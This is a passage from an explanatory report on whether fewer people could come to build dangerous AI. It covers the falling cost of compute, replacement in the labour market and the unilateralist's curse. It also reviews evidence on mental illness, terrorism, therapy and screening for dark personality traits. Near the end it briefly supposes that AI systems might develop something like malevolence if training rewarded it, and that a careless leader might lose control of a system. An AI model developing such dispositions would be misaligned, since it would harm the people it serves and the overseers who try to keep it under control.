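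The tripling is an assumption. The true g depends on how quickly costs fall and on how many people have budgets just below what building currently costs. One simple way to combine these is to suppose that the number of actors who can spend at least x is proportional to x^−α, a pattern that large fortunes roughly follow. If the cost falls by a factor of a each year, then

g = a^α

With a = 3 and α = 1, the number of able actors triples. If α is 0.5, meaning budgets are spread more thinly below the top, the number grows only 1.7-fold. If α is 2, it grows ninefold. We don't know α for potential AI builders, and the pattern would fail at the very top, where a few companies have budgets far larger than anyone else's. The formula also leaves out skilled staff and the supply of chips.

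#### How fast the cost is falling

There is more evidence about *a*, though it varies enormously. Computer hardware gets cheaper, and developers find ways to reach the same performance with less computing. Researchers usually call the second effect algorithmic progress, even when it comes from better training data.

The most quoted figure, about threefold a year, comes from a 2024 comparison of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 by Anson Ho and others. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the computing needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates the rate with a model that needed 10,000 specialised chips in 2022 and would have needed about 1,000 two years later. It also gives an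 estimate of hardware improvement at the same price, a factor of 1.3 a year. Together, the two rates would make *a* nearly four.

Newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability by combining their scores on 38 tests. They assumed that

C = k·ln F + b

where C is a model's ability, F is the computing used to train it, and b rises as methods improve. To find k, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, because each family used the same methods at different sizes. On average k was 0.168, while b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The computing needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. But one family implied a factor of four and another a factor of twenty, and the full range ran from one, meaning no progress at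 all, to fifty.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is more relevant to g because it measures how much less computing later developers need to match an ability that already exists. MIRI, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, looked at the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least computing. The computing needed fell by a factor of between 16 and 60 a year, depending on how MIRI combined the levels. For the following year, the analysis suggests a factor of about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

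Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates and settles on about ten a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The reviewer, who helped produce some of the estimates, acknowledges that companies rarely publish how much computing they used and that developers may train models to do well on the tests. Several reports from 2026 also give ranges, including 2 to 6 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and 3 to 60 in *The Closing Window*. These ranges come from the same few studies, so they add little independent evidence.

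Small developers may benefit less than the headline figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that many improvements work better at larger scales. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one in a small experiment, and 26 times as efficient in an experiment thirty times larger. If this holds generally, g would be lower, because newcomers have small budgets. But the experiments were tiny, and the researchers had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of real models.

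Copying could increase the number of builders. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's capabilities with about 3% of the computing. Distillation could make superhuman AI much cheaper to build, but only after someone has built the first system, so it would probably add more followers than first builders.

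All these studies measure existing models on existing tests. The first superhuman AI may need methods that nobody has found, and its starting price is unknown. Three is still a reasonable value for illustrating the delay, but the table's whole range is plausible. Limits on access to computing power would work by reducing g, whereas reducing the share of willing actors would leave g unchanged.

### A handful of companies

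Today only a few companies can build frontier models, so the results for large groups don't apply to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are six such companies and each has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in some period, making the total risk 26%. If one company stopped and the others carried on as before, the total risk would fall to 23%, which easily meets the one-point standard.

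A programme that made each company 10% less likely to build dangerous AI would lower the total risk to 24%. The same 10% cut lowered the risk by less than half a percentage point among Torres's 500 people. With so few companies, though, the cut would be equivalent to persuading six-tenths of one company. That is impossible, so in practice the effect would be all or nothing, depending on whether any founder, board or government changed course. A company's thousands of employees count as one actor here, unless enough of them refuse to work that the company cannot continue.

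The calculation also depends on the other five companies carrying on as before. If one company stops, its customers need another supplier, its engineers need jobs, and its investors have money to put elsewhere. As a result, the remaining companies could become faster or less careful, in which case the 23% would be too low.

### Replacement in the labour market

Economists can describe more exactly what happens when individuals refuse a job. If 1% fewer people are willing to do a certain kind of work at the current pay, employers offer more to fill the gaps. The higher pay attracts some people who would otherwise have done something else, and leads employers to leave some posts unfilled.

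Call the elasticity of supply e_s. It is the percentage by which the number of people offering to work rises when pay rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand, e_d, is the percentage by which the number of workers that employers want falls when pay rises by 1%. In a simple competitive market, pay rises by 1/(e_s + e_d) percent, and employment falls by

e_d / (e_s + e_d) percent

For example, let e_s be 1.5 and e_d be 0.5. If 10% of AI researchers decided to stop building dangerous AI, pay would rise by about 5%, and employers would employ 2.5% fewer researchers. Newcomers would replace three-quarters of those who left.

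80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, a 2014 article for people choosing careers, applies the same model to one person entering an industry. That person adds between zero and one jobs, and exactly half a job if supply and demand are equally elastic. The article says that economists have few good estimates for particular industries, and that the model does not apply where employers cannot find enough suitable people at any normal wage. Taking such a job adds nearly one worker, so refusing it should remove nearly one.

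Frontier AI companies are rich and would probably pay much more before cutting their research, so e_d may be low, which makes replacement easier. But few people know how to train the largest models, and learning takes years, so e_s may also be low, at least for a while, which makes replacement harder. If both are equally low, employment falls by half of the reduction in willing workers. Junior engineers are probably easier to replace than the most experienced researchers, who may be close to irreplaceable.

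The risk also depends on who fills the jobs. Somebody who refuses because the work is dangerous makes room for somebody who worries less. In the example with three-quarters replacement, ten careful researchers might leave and seven or eight less careful ones arrive. The company would be slightly smaller and perhaps more dangerous. This is one reason Neel Nanda's decision to stay at Google DeepMind is at least coherent, if his work does reduce the risk.

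AI could eventually replace the people who refuse to help build dangerous AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes research on better algorithms as intellectual work that AI may take over relatively early. A company that needed only a few human researchers could find them even if nearly everyone else refused.

### The most optimistic builder acts

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg showed that a similar problem arises even when everyone wants the best for humanity. In their example, several people could each take some action on their own. Each person estimates whether it would do more good than harm, and acts if they think it would. Some overestimate its value and others underestimate it. If the action is in fact harmful, the person most likely to take it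 is the one who most underestimates the harm, and everyone else's good judgement doesn't prevent it.

Let V be the true value of the action, which is negative if the action is harmful, and let each person's estimate be V plus a random error. If p is the probability that one person wrongly sees a benefit, the probability that at least one of N people does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is the same formula as in Torres's case, applied to mistakes about value instead of accidents. Bostrom and colleagues take V = −1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, which gives each person a 16% chance of wrongly seeing a benefit. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is then about 50% with four people and 97% with twenty.

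Auctions have the same problem. The winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value, and a large overestimate is more likely when there are more bidders.

Joseph Rotblat's willingness to help develop the atomic bomb changed twice, for reasons that had nothing to do with malice or poor education. In 1939 the Polish physicist realised that splitting uranium might cause an enormous explosion, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the risk of a German bomb was worse and confided in colleagues, which, according to Bostrom and colleagues, started the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. By then, the project could continue without him.

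According to the model, better judgement could lower the risk more than having fewer builders would. Going from four people to two lowers the chance of a mistaken action from 50% to 29%, while keeping all four but halving the typical size of their errors lowers it to 9%. With twenty people, halving their number leaves the chance at 82%, while halving their errors lowers it to 37%. But the improvement has to reach the most overconfident person. If three of the four become better judges and the other doesn't improve, the chance is still 21%.

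Another remedy is for people to act less often on their own judgement. In the same model, four people who all know about the problem do best if each acts only when the benefit seems quite large. They could also vote, or defer to an institution. In 1974 American microbiologists who still wanted to do research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, agreed to pause the work until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines.

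Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their principle of deference, since many valuable changes began with people who ignored the majority. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked documents about the Vietnam War that most of his colleagues would presumably have kept secret. They add, however, that people may remember the successes better than the failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* replies to them by building on their concession. This objection to deference seems weaker for superhuman AI, because a bad decision might be impossible to reverse, although an overcautious majority could also delay something valuable.

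AI developers differ from the people in the model in two ways. They stand to gain money and power, so some would act even if they expected the world to be worse off. Their errors are also probably not independent. If every company trusts the same faulty safety method, removing a few of them won't help.

### When a small reduction matters

A small drop in willingness would most affect a project that needs several people it cannot replace. Suppose it needs ten, and each independently has a 95% chance of being willing. The chance that all ten agree is about 60%. If each person's chance falls to 90%, the chance that all agree falls to about 35%. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, since any one participant can spoil the plan. This is a good reason to care about scarce specialists and the few suppliers of essential equipment. In practice, though, a company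 would look for people who already agreed with its plans and try not to depend on any one of them.

A short delay can also be valuable if the danger will end soon. Suppose a reliable way to control superhuman AI will be ready in two years, and the risk before then is 10%. Even if the number of able actors is growing quickly, cutting the number of willing actors by a tenth throughout those two years lowers the risk to about 9%, which just about meets the one-point standard. If no solution is coming, the same cut only delays the danger by a few weeks.

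Governments may have only a limited time in which a delay would help them. *The Closing Window* warns that they could lose the ability to monitor dangerous training as it moves from large data centres to small clusters, and eventually perhaps to a single consumer graphics chip. Having fewer willing builders would not postpone this loss unless so many researchers stopped that algorithmic progress slowed, but it might mean that fewer people were waiting to take advantage of it.

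## Would treating mental illness reduce the number of builders?

Nobody seems to have tested whether treating a mental illness changes anyone's willingness to build dangerous AI, but it plausibly could for some people. Some want to die and take others with them, such as the school shooters on Torres's list of dangerous agents or the depressed people whom Pistono and Yampolskiy imagine seeking suicide by AI. Others are lonely or distressed, and an apocalyptic group such as Aum Shinrikyo might recruit them. Better care could mean fewer people of both kinds. It would then address the wish to cause harm, the reason for building dangerous AI that has the least support among today's developers.

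Care might also improve the judgement of people who already run or work at AI companies. An executive in a manic episode, a state of abnormally high energy and confidence, may dismiss a warning he would otherwise take seriously, and an exhausted engineer may miss a fault. Treatment would probably do less to reduce competition. A healthy executive may still believe, perhaps correctly, that a rival will finish first, although a less suspicious one might find it easier to trust an agreement.

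The nearest evidence comes from research on violent crime, terrorism and people who start companies.

### Severe mental illness and violent crime

Every resident of Sweden has an identification number that appears in both hospital and court records. *The Population Impact of Severe Mental Illness on Violent Crime* (Fazel and Grann, 2006) used these numbers to trace 98,082 people who left hospital between 1988 and 2000 with a diagnosis of schizophrenia or another psychosis, an illness in which people lose touch with reality. Over those 13 years, courts convicted 6.6% of the patients of a violent crime, compared with 1.8% of the general population.

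To estimate how much violence the illnesses might account for, Fazel and Grann compared r, the rate of violent crime in the whole population, with r₀, the rate among people who had not been patients of this kind:

share = (r − r₀) / r

There were 45 violent crimes per 1,000 inhabitants overall and about 43 per 1,000 among non-patients. The difference was 5.2% of the overall rate, calculated before rounding. It was only 3.1% for common assault but 18.2% for homicide and attempted homicide.

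The formula overstates the effect of illness because it attributes the whole difference between the rates to it. Drug and alcohol abuse, poverty and earlier crimes also play a part, and the count includes people who first entered hospital after their crime. A later review by Fazel, Gulati and colleagues (2009), *Schizophrenia and Violence*, found six estimates of this share, none above 10%. It also pooled five studies of homicide and found that people with schizophrenia or another psychosis were much more likely to have killed someone than the general population, though very few had done so (about 0.3%, compared with 0.02%).

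Medication for mental illness seems to reduce violent crime. Fazel, Zetterqvist and colleagues (2014), in *Antipsychotics, mood stabilisers, and risk of violent crime*, followed 82,647 Swedish patients for up to four years and compared each patient's rate of violent crime on and off medication. This removes the influence of anything that stays constant in a person's life, such as genes or childhood. The rate was 45% lower while patients were on antipsychotics and 24% lower while they were on mood stabilisers, but only patients with bipolar disorder clearly benefited from mood stabilisers.

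The comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes that coincide with a change in medication. For instance, somebody planning a crime might stop collecting prescriptions. But the results were similar whether patients were starting or stopping treatment, and higher doses of antipsychotics went with larger reductions. There was no reduction with a common type of antidepressant, so regular contact with doctors probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

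Treatment can therefore make some people less violent, but the effect on a whole society is much smaller. In the 2006 study, patients committed about 7% of the recorded violent crimes. Even if none of them had been on medication, and giving them all antipsychotics had prevented 45% of their crimes, violent crime in Sweden would have fallen by roughly 3%. If the number of willing builders also fell by 3%, while the number of actors able to build dangerous AI tripled every year, the fall would offset about ten days of growth.

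A supporter of the claim could reply that mental illness accounts for a larger share of homicides than of assaults, so it might account for an even larger share of attempts to kill everyone. Terrorism is a better test of this than ordinary crime, because terrorist attacks are also rare, planned and often aimed at many people.

### Terrorists in groups and alone

Gill, Clemmow and colleagues (2020) reviewed 25 studies in *Systematic Review of Mental Health Problems and Violent Extremism* and found rates of mental health problems from 0% to 57%. Among the 1,705 people for whom they could count confirmed diagnoses, 14.4% had one. The rate was 17% in studies that used police or court files and 10% in studies that used only public sources, such as news reports.

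*Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour* (Sarma, Carthy and Cox, 2022) is a larger study, covering 73 samples and 13,648 people. In the samples with suitable data, 17.4% had been diagnosed with a mental disorder at some point in their lives, compared with an estimated 29% of the general population. Including suspected disorders and milder psychological problems raised the figure to 25.5%. Sarma and colleagues rated every study as having a high risk of bias, and journalists can easily miss a diagnosis, so terrorists may not be healthier than other people. But there is no good evidence that they are generally more ill.

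Terrorists who act alone may be an exception. In *Mental Health Disorders and the Terrorist*, Corner, Gill and Mason (2016) found a mental disorder in about 40% of lone actors and 20% of "solo" actors, who attack by themselves but with training or equipment from a group. The rate was just over 5% for people working in pairs and under 3% for members of groups. A likely explanation is that a secret organisation needs people who keep appointments and don't attract attention, so it turns away anybody who seems unreliable.

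Even for lone actors, the figures suggest that treatment would have a limited effect. If 40% of them have had a disorder, compared with 29% of everyone else, people with a disorder are about 1.6 times as likely to become lone attackers. If the disorders caused this whole difference, curing all of them would prevent about 15% of lone attacks, because most of the attackers with a disorder would have attacked anyway. The 15% is only a rough guide, since studies count disorders in different ways.

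The contrast between groups and individuals is also less certain than those percentages suggest. *Psychopathology of Young Terrorist Offenders, and the Interaction With Ideology and Grievances*, a Dutch study, used reports that psychiatrists and psychologists had written for the courts. Among offenders who had committed their crimes with others, 77% of the young and 69% of the adults showed a disorder or at least relevant symptoms or traits, only slightly below the 81% and 73% for all young and adult offenders with reports. These figures include much more than confirmed diagnoses, and about a third of the offenders had no report. If courts mainly requested reports on people who seemed troubled, the true rates would be lower. Still, trained examiners may notice problems that newspapers don't report.

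The figures for groups are more relevant to superhuman AI at present, because a builder needs investors and colleagues, who would probably notice a disabling illness. The figures for lone actors will be a better guide if one person can ever afford to build superhuman AI.

#### People who want to die

Ariel Merari and colleagues interviewed and tested would-be suicide bombers in prison, along with organisers and other terrorists. More than half of the 15 would-be bombers had depressive symptoms, and 40% had suicidal tendencies. In a comparison group, 8% had depressive symptoms and nobody had suicidal tendencies. The organisers scored higher than the bombers on ego strength, roughly the ability to cope with stress. These are tiny samples from one conflict, but they suggest that people who carry out suicide attacks may be quite different from those who organise them. An AI project needs organisers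 and engineers, but it doesn't need anyone who is willing to die.

It is also unclear whether treating depression would reduce violence. Depression raises the risk of suicide, but Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2015) described its association with violent crime as uncertain when they set out to study it in *Depression and violence*. In the study of medication, patients with depression had a 23% lower rate of violent crime while on antipsychotics, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half the usual rate to slightly above it.

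Mental illness doesn't necessarily stop people from carrying out a plan. When Corner and Gill compared lone terrorists with and without a mental disorder, those with one were at least as likely to stockpile weapons, train and complete an attack. Some mentally ill attackers could presumably use a dangerous technology if it were easy to operate. But building a frontier model requires much more than stockpiling weapons does, including years of cooperation with other skilled people.

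### A therapy programme in Liberia

The best evidence for the claim comes from an experiment with men in Liberia who were at high risk of committing crimes. In *Reducing Crime and Violence*, Blattman, Jamison and Sheridan (2017) randomly assigned the men to eight weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy, a $200 grant, both or neither. The therapy teaches people to notice and change the habits of thought that get them into trouble. Because the assignment was random, differences in the men's backgrounds are unlikely to explain the results.

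Therapy alone and cash alone reduced crime and violence at first, but the effects faded. Men who received therapy and then cash committed far less crime and violence for at least a year.

Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years*, followed up the 999 men a decade later. Antisocial behaviour, such as robbery and drug selling, was 0.2 standard deviations lower among those who had received only therapy and 0.25 lower among those who had also received cash. If the behaviour follows a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 moves the average man to about the 42nd percentile of the untreated group. A small shift can make a large difference to serious offences, which are at the far end of the curve. In a 2022 draft, *Cognitive Behavior Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over 10 Years*, the team reported that men who had received therapy,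 with or without cash, were about half as likely as untreated men to do several of these things. The improvement was much greater than experts had predicted, and most of it was among the men at highest risk.

Therapy alone had a larger effect after ten years than after one, although we would expect the effect of a short course to fade. This may be because new habits take years to make a difference, or because chance made the early effect look too small or the later one too large.

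The researchers think the cash helped by giving the men more time to practise what they had learned. It did not work by lifting them out of poverty. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy as a Cost-Effective Tool for Sustained Violence Reduction* (2022), most of the small businesses the men started had failed within a year, and their incomes were no better after ten years.

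The trial shows that a cheap programme run by non-specialists can change adults who do real harm, which sceptics of the first link might not expect. But the programme offered its participants a way out of a dangerous and poorly paid life. AI researchers have high pay, an interesting job and colleagues who admire their work. They may also have plenty of self-control already, and teaching more of it to those who don't would help them finish their projects.

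The improvement among the highest-risk men is encouraging because these are the people a programme needs to reach. But the organisers in Liberia could find them, and it is much harder to tell which AI researcher or company founder to worry about.

### Fewer founders, or more capable ones?

Mental health care might even increase the number of builders. Several surveys suggest that founders have more psychiatric conditions than other people, so treatment might help more people found and lead AI companies.

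In the best-known survey of entrepreneurs' mental health, the psychiatrist Michael Freeman and colleagues questioned 242 entrepreneurs and 93 other people. According to the World Economic Forum's *Wellbeing and Mental Health* (2019), 49% of the entrepreneurs reported having a mental health condition at some point in their lives, and they were twice as likely as the comparison group to have had suicidal thoughts or a stay in a psychiatric hospital. A chart in Voronoi's *The Link Between Entrepreneurship and Mental Health Conditions* gives the rates for four conditions.

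| Condition | Entrepreneurs | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 30% | 15% |
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) | 29% | 5% |
| Addiction | 12% | 4% |
| Bipolar disorder | 11% | 1% |

These numbers are easy to overinterpret. The participants reported their own conditions, and nobody examined them. Many came from pools of business school students and staff or from a psychology pool, so they may not resemble entrepreneurs in general, let alone the few who run AI companies. Only one person in the comparison group, about 1% of it, reported bipolar disorder. If one more had, entrepreneurs would have looked about five times as likely as others to have the disorder, rather than ten.

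The size of the gap also depends on the comparison group. In a Fortune (2025) article, researchers compared a 30% rate of depression among entrepreneurs with 7% in the United States population, which makes the gap look twice as large as it does with Freeman's comparison group. They also cite a survey in which 87% of founders reported anxiety, depression or burnout. But burnout may result from running a company, in which case it can't explain why anyone started one.

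If the association is real, successful treatment might leave a few people content to work for somebody else. Someone with ADHD may find ordinary employment unbearable, and someone with bipolar disorder may start an ambitious company during a period of unusual energy. Freeman's results suggest that this effect would be limited, because another 23% of the entrepreneurs had no condition themselves but had relatives who did. If a milder form of the same temperament leads such people to start companies, treatment would not change that, because they have no illness to treat.

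Treatment might also help founders succeed. The researchers in Fortune argue that founders should be looked after because well-being makes new companies grow. Wharton Magazine describes a project at the University of Pennsylvania's business school that aims to support founders without trying to make their minds more "normal", on the grounds that the traits behind innovation are inseparable from those behind the risks. Programmes like this are meant to make companies more successful, so if they work at an AI company with poor safety practices, they could make the world less safe.

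As an invented example, suppose treatment led 10% of potential founders to do something else and raised the success rate of the rest by a fifth. The number of successful companies would rise by 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). The two effects would cancel out if the success rate rose by about 11% instead. No study has measured either effect for AI companies, so it isn't possible to say whether treatment would lead to more of them or fewer.

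Better judgement could still make up for greater capability. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, most of the danger comes from whoever is most overconfident, and one founder with untreated mania could be that person. Treating him might do more good than treating a thousand others. But he would have to accept that he was ill while investors were rewarding him for his confidence. Treatment would also not correct a mistaken belief he shared with his healthy colleagues, such as that a faulty safety test was reliable.

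Treating mental illness could also increase the number of builders. Some people hold back from AI work because they are anxious about where it may lead. A therapist might reasonably help such a person worry less and return to work. If the worry was justified, there would then be one fewer cautious person or one more builder of dangerous AI.

### From common violence to a rare project

Most of the evidence that treatment works concerns behaviour common enough to measure. Fazel and colleagues explain that even for violent crime among psychiatric patients, randomised trials of medication would need to be impossibly large, because too few participants would commit a crime. Deliberately building a destructive AI is much rarer, so no trial of mental health care could directly detect a change in it. Any estimate has to assume that treatments which reduce violent crime also reduce this very different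 behaviour.

Even if treatment reduces violent crime, it is doubtful that it would also reduce the number of people building dangerous AI. Many violent crimes happen in a moment of anger, fear or confusion, and a patient who is calmer at that moment may not commit one. An AI project lasts for years, and its leaders can be calm and keep working because their reasons for building don't depend on their mood. A programme could also make thousands of patients less aggressive on average without affecting the one person who has a settled plan, who may see nothing wrong with himself and never come to the clinic.

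Potential builders would also be extremely rare among patients. Suppose that in a country of 100 million people, 100 would deliberately build a destructive AI if they could. Suppose also that 40 of those 100 have had a mental disorder, the high rate that Corner and colleagues found among lone terrorists. By Sarma and colleagues' estimate, about 29 million people in the country would have had a disorder. Only one in 725,000 of them would be a potential builder, and the other 60 potential builders would never have had one.

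A health service that treats everyone who needs care would not have to find those 40 people, but it would help with AI only if treatment happened to change their plans. Looking for them among the patients would almost certainly fail, and it could do harm, because people may avoid doctors if they expect to be seen as a possible threat to humanity.

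## Can dark traits be treated, or kept away from power?

Some people who would never visit a clinic have personality traits that trouble others far more than themselves. Psychologists call four of these traits the "dark tetrad". Narcissism is an inflated sense of self-importance and a craving for admiration. Machiavellianism is a willingness to manipulate and deceive people for one's own ends. Psychopathy combines callousness and a lack of guilt with boldness and impulsiveness. Sadism is pleasure in other people's suffering.

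Nearly everyone has at least one dark trait to a small degree. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, point out that many people flatter their superiors or enjoy a political opponent's minor misfortune. They call someone malevolent only if at least some of the traits are very strong. The traits tend to occur together and stay fairly stable over a lifetime, and they are partly genetic.

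Treatment usually starts with a patient who wants to change. Most depressed people do, but narcissists often don't. A narcissist may think his high opinion of himself is accurate, and if his confidence has won him promotions, he has some evidence for it.

### What treatment has achieved

Doctors do diagnose people whose dark traits are extreme, often with antisocial personality disorder, a lasting pattern of disregard for rules and other people's rights. *Psychological interventions for antisocial personality disorder* (Gibbon, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020), a review of trials for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, found too little good evidence to recommend or reject any psychological treatment. One programme for people leaving prison made no difference to the number of offences reported one year after their release, although that result is very uncertain.

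The evidence on medication is no better. *Pharmacological interventions for antisocial personality disorder* (Khalifa, Gibbon and colleagues, 2020) found only unreplicated studies, mostly of older drugs. An effective drug may exist, but these trials can't identify it.

Treatment may even make psychopaths more violent. In 1992 the Canadian researchers Marnie Rice, Grant Harris and Catherine Cormier reported on a programme at a maximum-security psychiatric hospital, where patients spent much of their time in intensive group therapy. About 77% of the psychopathic patients later committed another violent offence, compared with 55% of similar men who had gone to prison instead. Patients who were not psychopaths did better than comparable prisoners. Perhaps the psychopaths learned to read other people's feelings and used this to manipulate them. But the researchers did not assign the men to the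 hospital or prison at random, and the programme used coercive methods that a modern hospital would not allow.

The therapy trial in Liberia gives more reason for hope, because the men at highest risk changed the most. But it measured crime and violence, and a callous man who stops robbing people may still be callous. Character could matter more in somebody who controls a powerful AI than in somebody with little power.

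These studies also miss the people who may be most dangerous. A standard checklist for psychopathy has one group of items covering cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt, and another covering impulsiveness, angry outbursts and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann worry most about people who score high on the first group and low on the second. Such people can control themselves, so they are less likely to go to prison or need a therapist, and more likely to finish a project that takes ten years.

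### Are such people common at the top?

Estimates of how common psychopathy is depend heavily on the test. In 2021, Sanz-García and colleagues pooled studies of more than 11,000 adults and estimated that 4.5% of the general population are psychopaths. Using only the studies that relied on the standard checklist, they estimated 1.2%. No comparable figure exists for strong dark traits in general, because that would first require a cutoff for what counts as strong.

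In the best-known study of executives, Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare assessed 203 American managers and executives in 2010. About 4% reached the usual cut-off for psychopathy, several times the rate in the general population. But that was only eight people, and everyone in the study had been picked by their company for management training. Colleagues tended to rate the high scorers as charismatic and creative but poor at managing people and getting things done. A 2019 review by Karen Landay and colleagues found that psychopathic people were only slightly more likely than others to become leaders.

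Most of the evidence on politicians comes from experts who rate them from a distance. Althaus and Baumann cite ratings in which autocratic politicians scored higher on dark traits than the average politician, and a study in which more altruistic American presidents were less likely to use military force. They acknowledge that such judgements can be circular, since historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in a leader who did great harm and overlook them in one who did good.

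Nobody seems to have published a proper assessment of dark traits in the people who run AI companies. Studies of other executives give only a weak reason to expect these traits to be more common among AI leaders than in the general population. But even a low rate could matter. If 50 people made all the important decisions about frontier AI, and each had a 1% chance of being a psychopath, there would be a 39% chance that at least one was. At 4%, the chance would be 87%. They would not all have equal influence, however, and a psychopath on a board may be unable to do much if the others object.

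### What advanced AI would add

Althaus and Baumann argue from history that people with strong dark traits often want power, and that in a violent struggle they have an advantage over anyone who hesitates to betray or kill. Hitler, Stalin and Mao all showed such traits and together caused the deaths of tens of millions of people. Political instability and extreme ideologies also contributed, but Althaus and Baumann think the leaders' personalities mattered too. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did much less harm.

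People with dark traits tend to take more risks, so a malevolent leader of an advanced AI project might ignore warnings and skip precautions, and then lose control of the system. Such a leader might also make threats more readily and compromise less, which would make conflict with rivals more likely.

If a dictator kept control of a superhuman AI, the outcome might be worse still, because he would no longer need soldiers or officials who might one day refuse an order. If the technology also let him live indefinitely, his rule might never end. A sadist in that position could cause more suffering than any earlier tyrant could. Technical work to make AI do what its owner wants would not prevent any of this, and could make it easier.

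These scenarios are speculative, as Althaus and Baumann acknowledge. They also say the evidence is fairly weak that malevolent leaders worsen broad problems such as war and corruption. But the argument requires only one malevolent person to reach the right position.

### Testing candidates for power

Since treatment looks unpromising, Althaus and Baumann concentrate on keeping malevolent people out of powerful positions. Most existing tests of malevolence are questionnaires or interviews, and an intelligent liar can pass them. So they want researchers to develop tests that are hard to cheat.

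They consider several possibilities and see problems with each:

- **Asking former colleagues and friends** makes lying harder, but a manipulative person may have charmed, bribed or frightened them.
- **Performance tests** that hide what they are measuring would be harder to fake, but the few that exist don't seem to measure personality well.
- **Brain scans** might reveal pleasure at the sight of someone in pain. But researchers would have to develop them using known psychopaths, who may differ from those who have avoided detection. It also seems unfair to judge people by their brains instead of their conduct.

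A government could misuse any such test by declaring its opponents to be psychopaths. Even an honest tester would make mistakes. Suppose ten of 1,000 candidates are malevolent, and a test catches nine out of ten malevolent people but wrongly flags one in ten of the others. It would flag nine malevolent people and 99 innocent ones, so only about 8% of those who failed would be malevolent. Among those who passed, roughly one in 900 would be.

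Using such a test for ordinary work would be cruel, but a few positions may justify it. Applicants for the highest security clearances already accept interviews with their former spouses and neighbours, a review of their psychiatric records, and sometimes a lie detector test.

Althaus and Baumann argue that a trusted test would help even where people already had suspicions. Many people suspected that Hitler and Stalin were malevolent, but without objective evidence, others could dismiss the accusation as slander. Harry Truman, who negotiated with Stalin as American president, believed Stalin would keep his agreements. A public test result would have been harder to ignore. But some voters like ruthless leaders, and some investors may too.

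Persuading people to give up AI work can backfire, because a careful researcher who resigns may be replaced by someone less careful. Screening is less likely to have this problem, because whoever a company hires instead of a malevolent candidate will probably be an improvement. But somebody needs the authority to reject the candidate. A board can test the next chief executive, but a founder who controls most of the votes can refuse the test or replace the board. A rejected candidate with rich friends can also start another company.

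#### Political and technical safeguards

Other safeguards don't require anyone to identify malevolent people. Elections, courts and the separation of powers limit what any leader can do. Althaus and Baumann favour strengthening democracy, reducing polarisation and electing more women, since strong dark traits are more common among men. They admit that many people already work on these problems, so the easiest improvements may already have been made.

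Althaus and Baumann also want developers to consider whose judgement shapes an AI, because some training methods rely on human feedback and a sadist would be a poor choice to provide it. AI systems might also develop something like malevolence on their own if their training rewarded it, so Althaus and Baumann suggest training environments that reward cooperation.

Althaus and Baumann's most controversial proposal is that if parents ever use technology to choose their children's traits, they should avoid embryos with the highest genetic risk of dark traits. They do not advocate genetic enhancement, and they think public campaigning for such selection would be premature. They fear, among other things, that a dictatorship would use the method to breed out rebelliousness. Even if selection began next year, it would not affect who runs AI companies for decades, because the children would be too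 young.

80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* identifies very little work on this whole area and calls the size of the problem unclear.

### People who want chaos

Torres's typology includes loners with private grievances, who are unlikely ever to face a test for high office. Some of them may share what Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023) call the need for chaos, a desire for a new beginning through the destruction of the established order. *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* reports eight surveys, conducted between 2018 and 2022, of 10,921 Americans in total. Respondents rated their agreement with statements such as "I think society should be burned to the ground" and one about occasionally feeling an urge to destroy beautiful things.

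In *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues (2021) asked 12,250 people in four countries whether they agreed with seven of these statements, and grouped people who gave similar answers. Most people disagreed with the statements.

| Group | United States | United Kingdom | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with nearly everything | 69% | 70% | 66% | 60% |
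| Wanted to tear down institutions and rebuild | 10% | 13% | 8% | 11% |
| Gave answers near the middle | 17% | 15% | 16% | 21% |
| Agreed with nearly everything | 5% | 3% | 10% | 8% |

Members of the last group said that they enjoyed hearing about natural disasters abroad, and that they fantasised about a disaster that would kill most of humanity so that a small group could start again.

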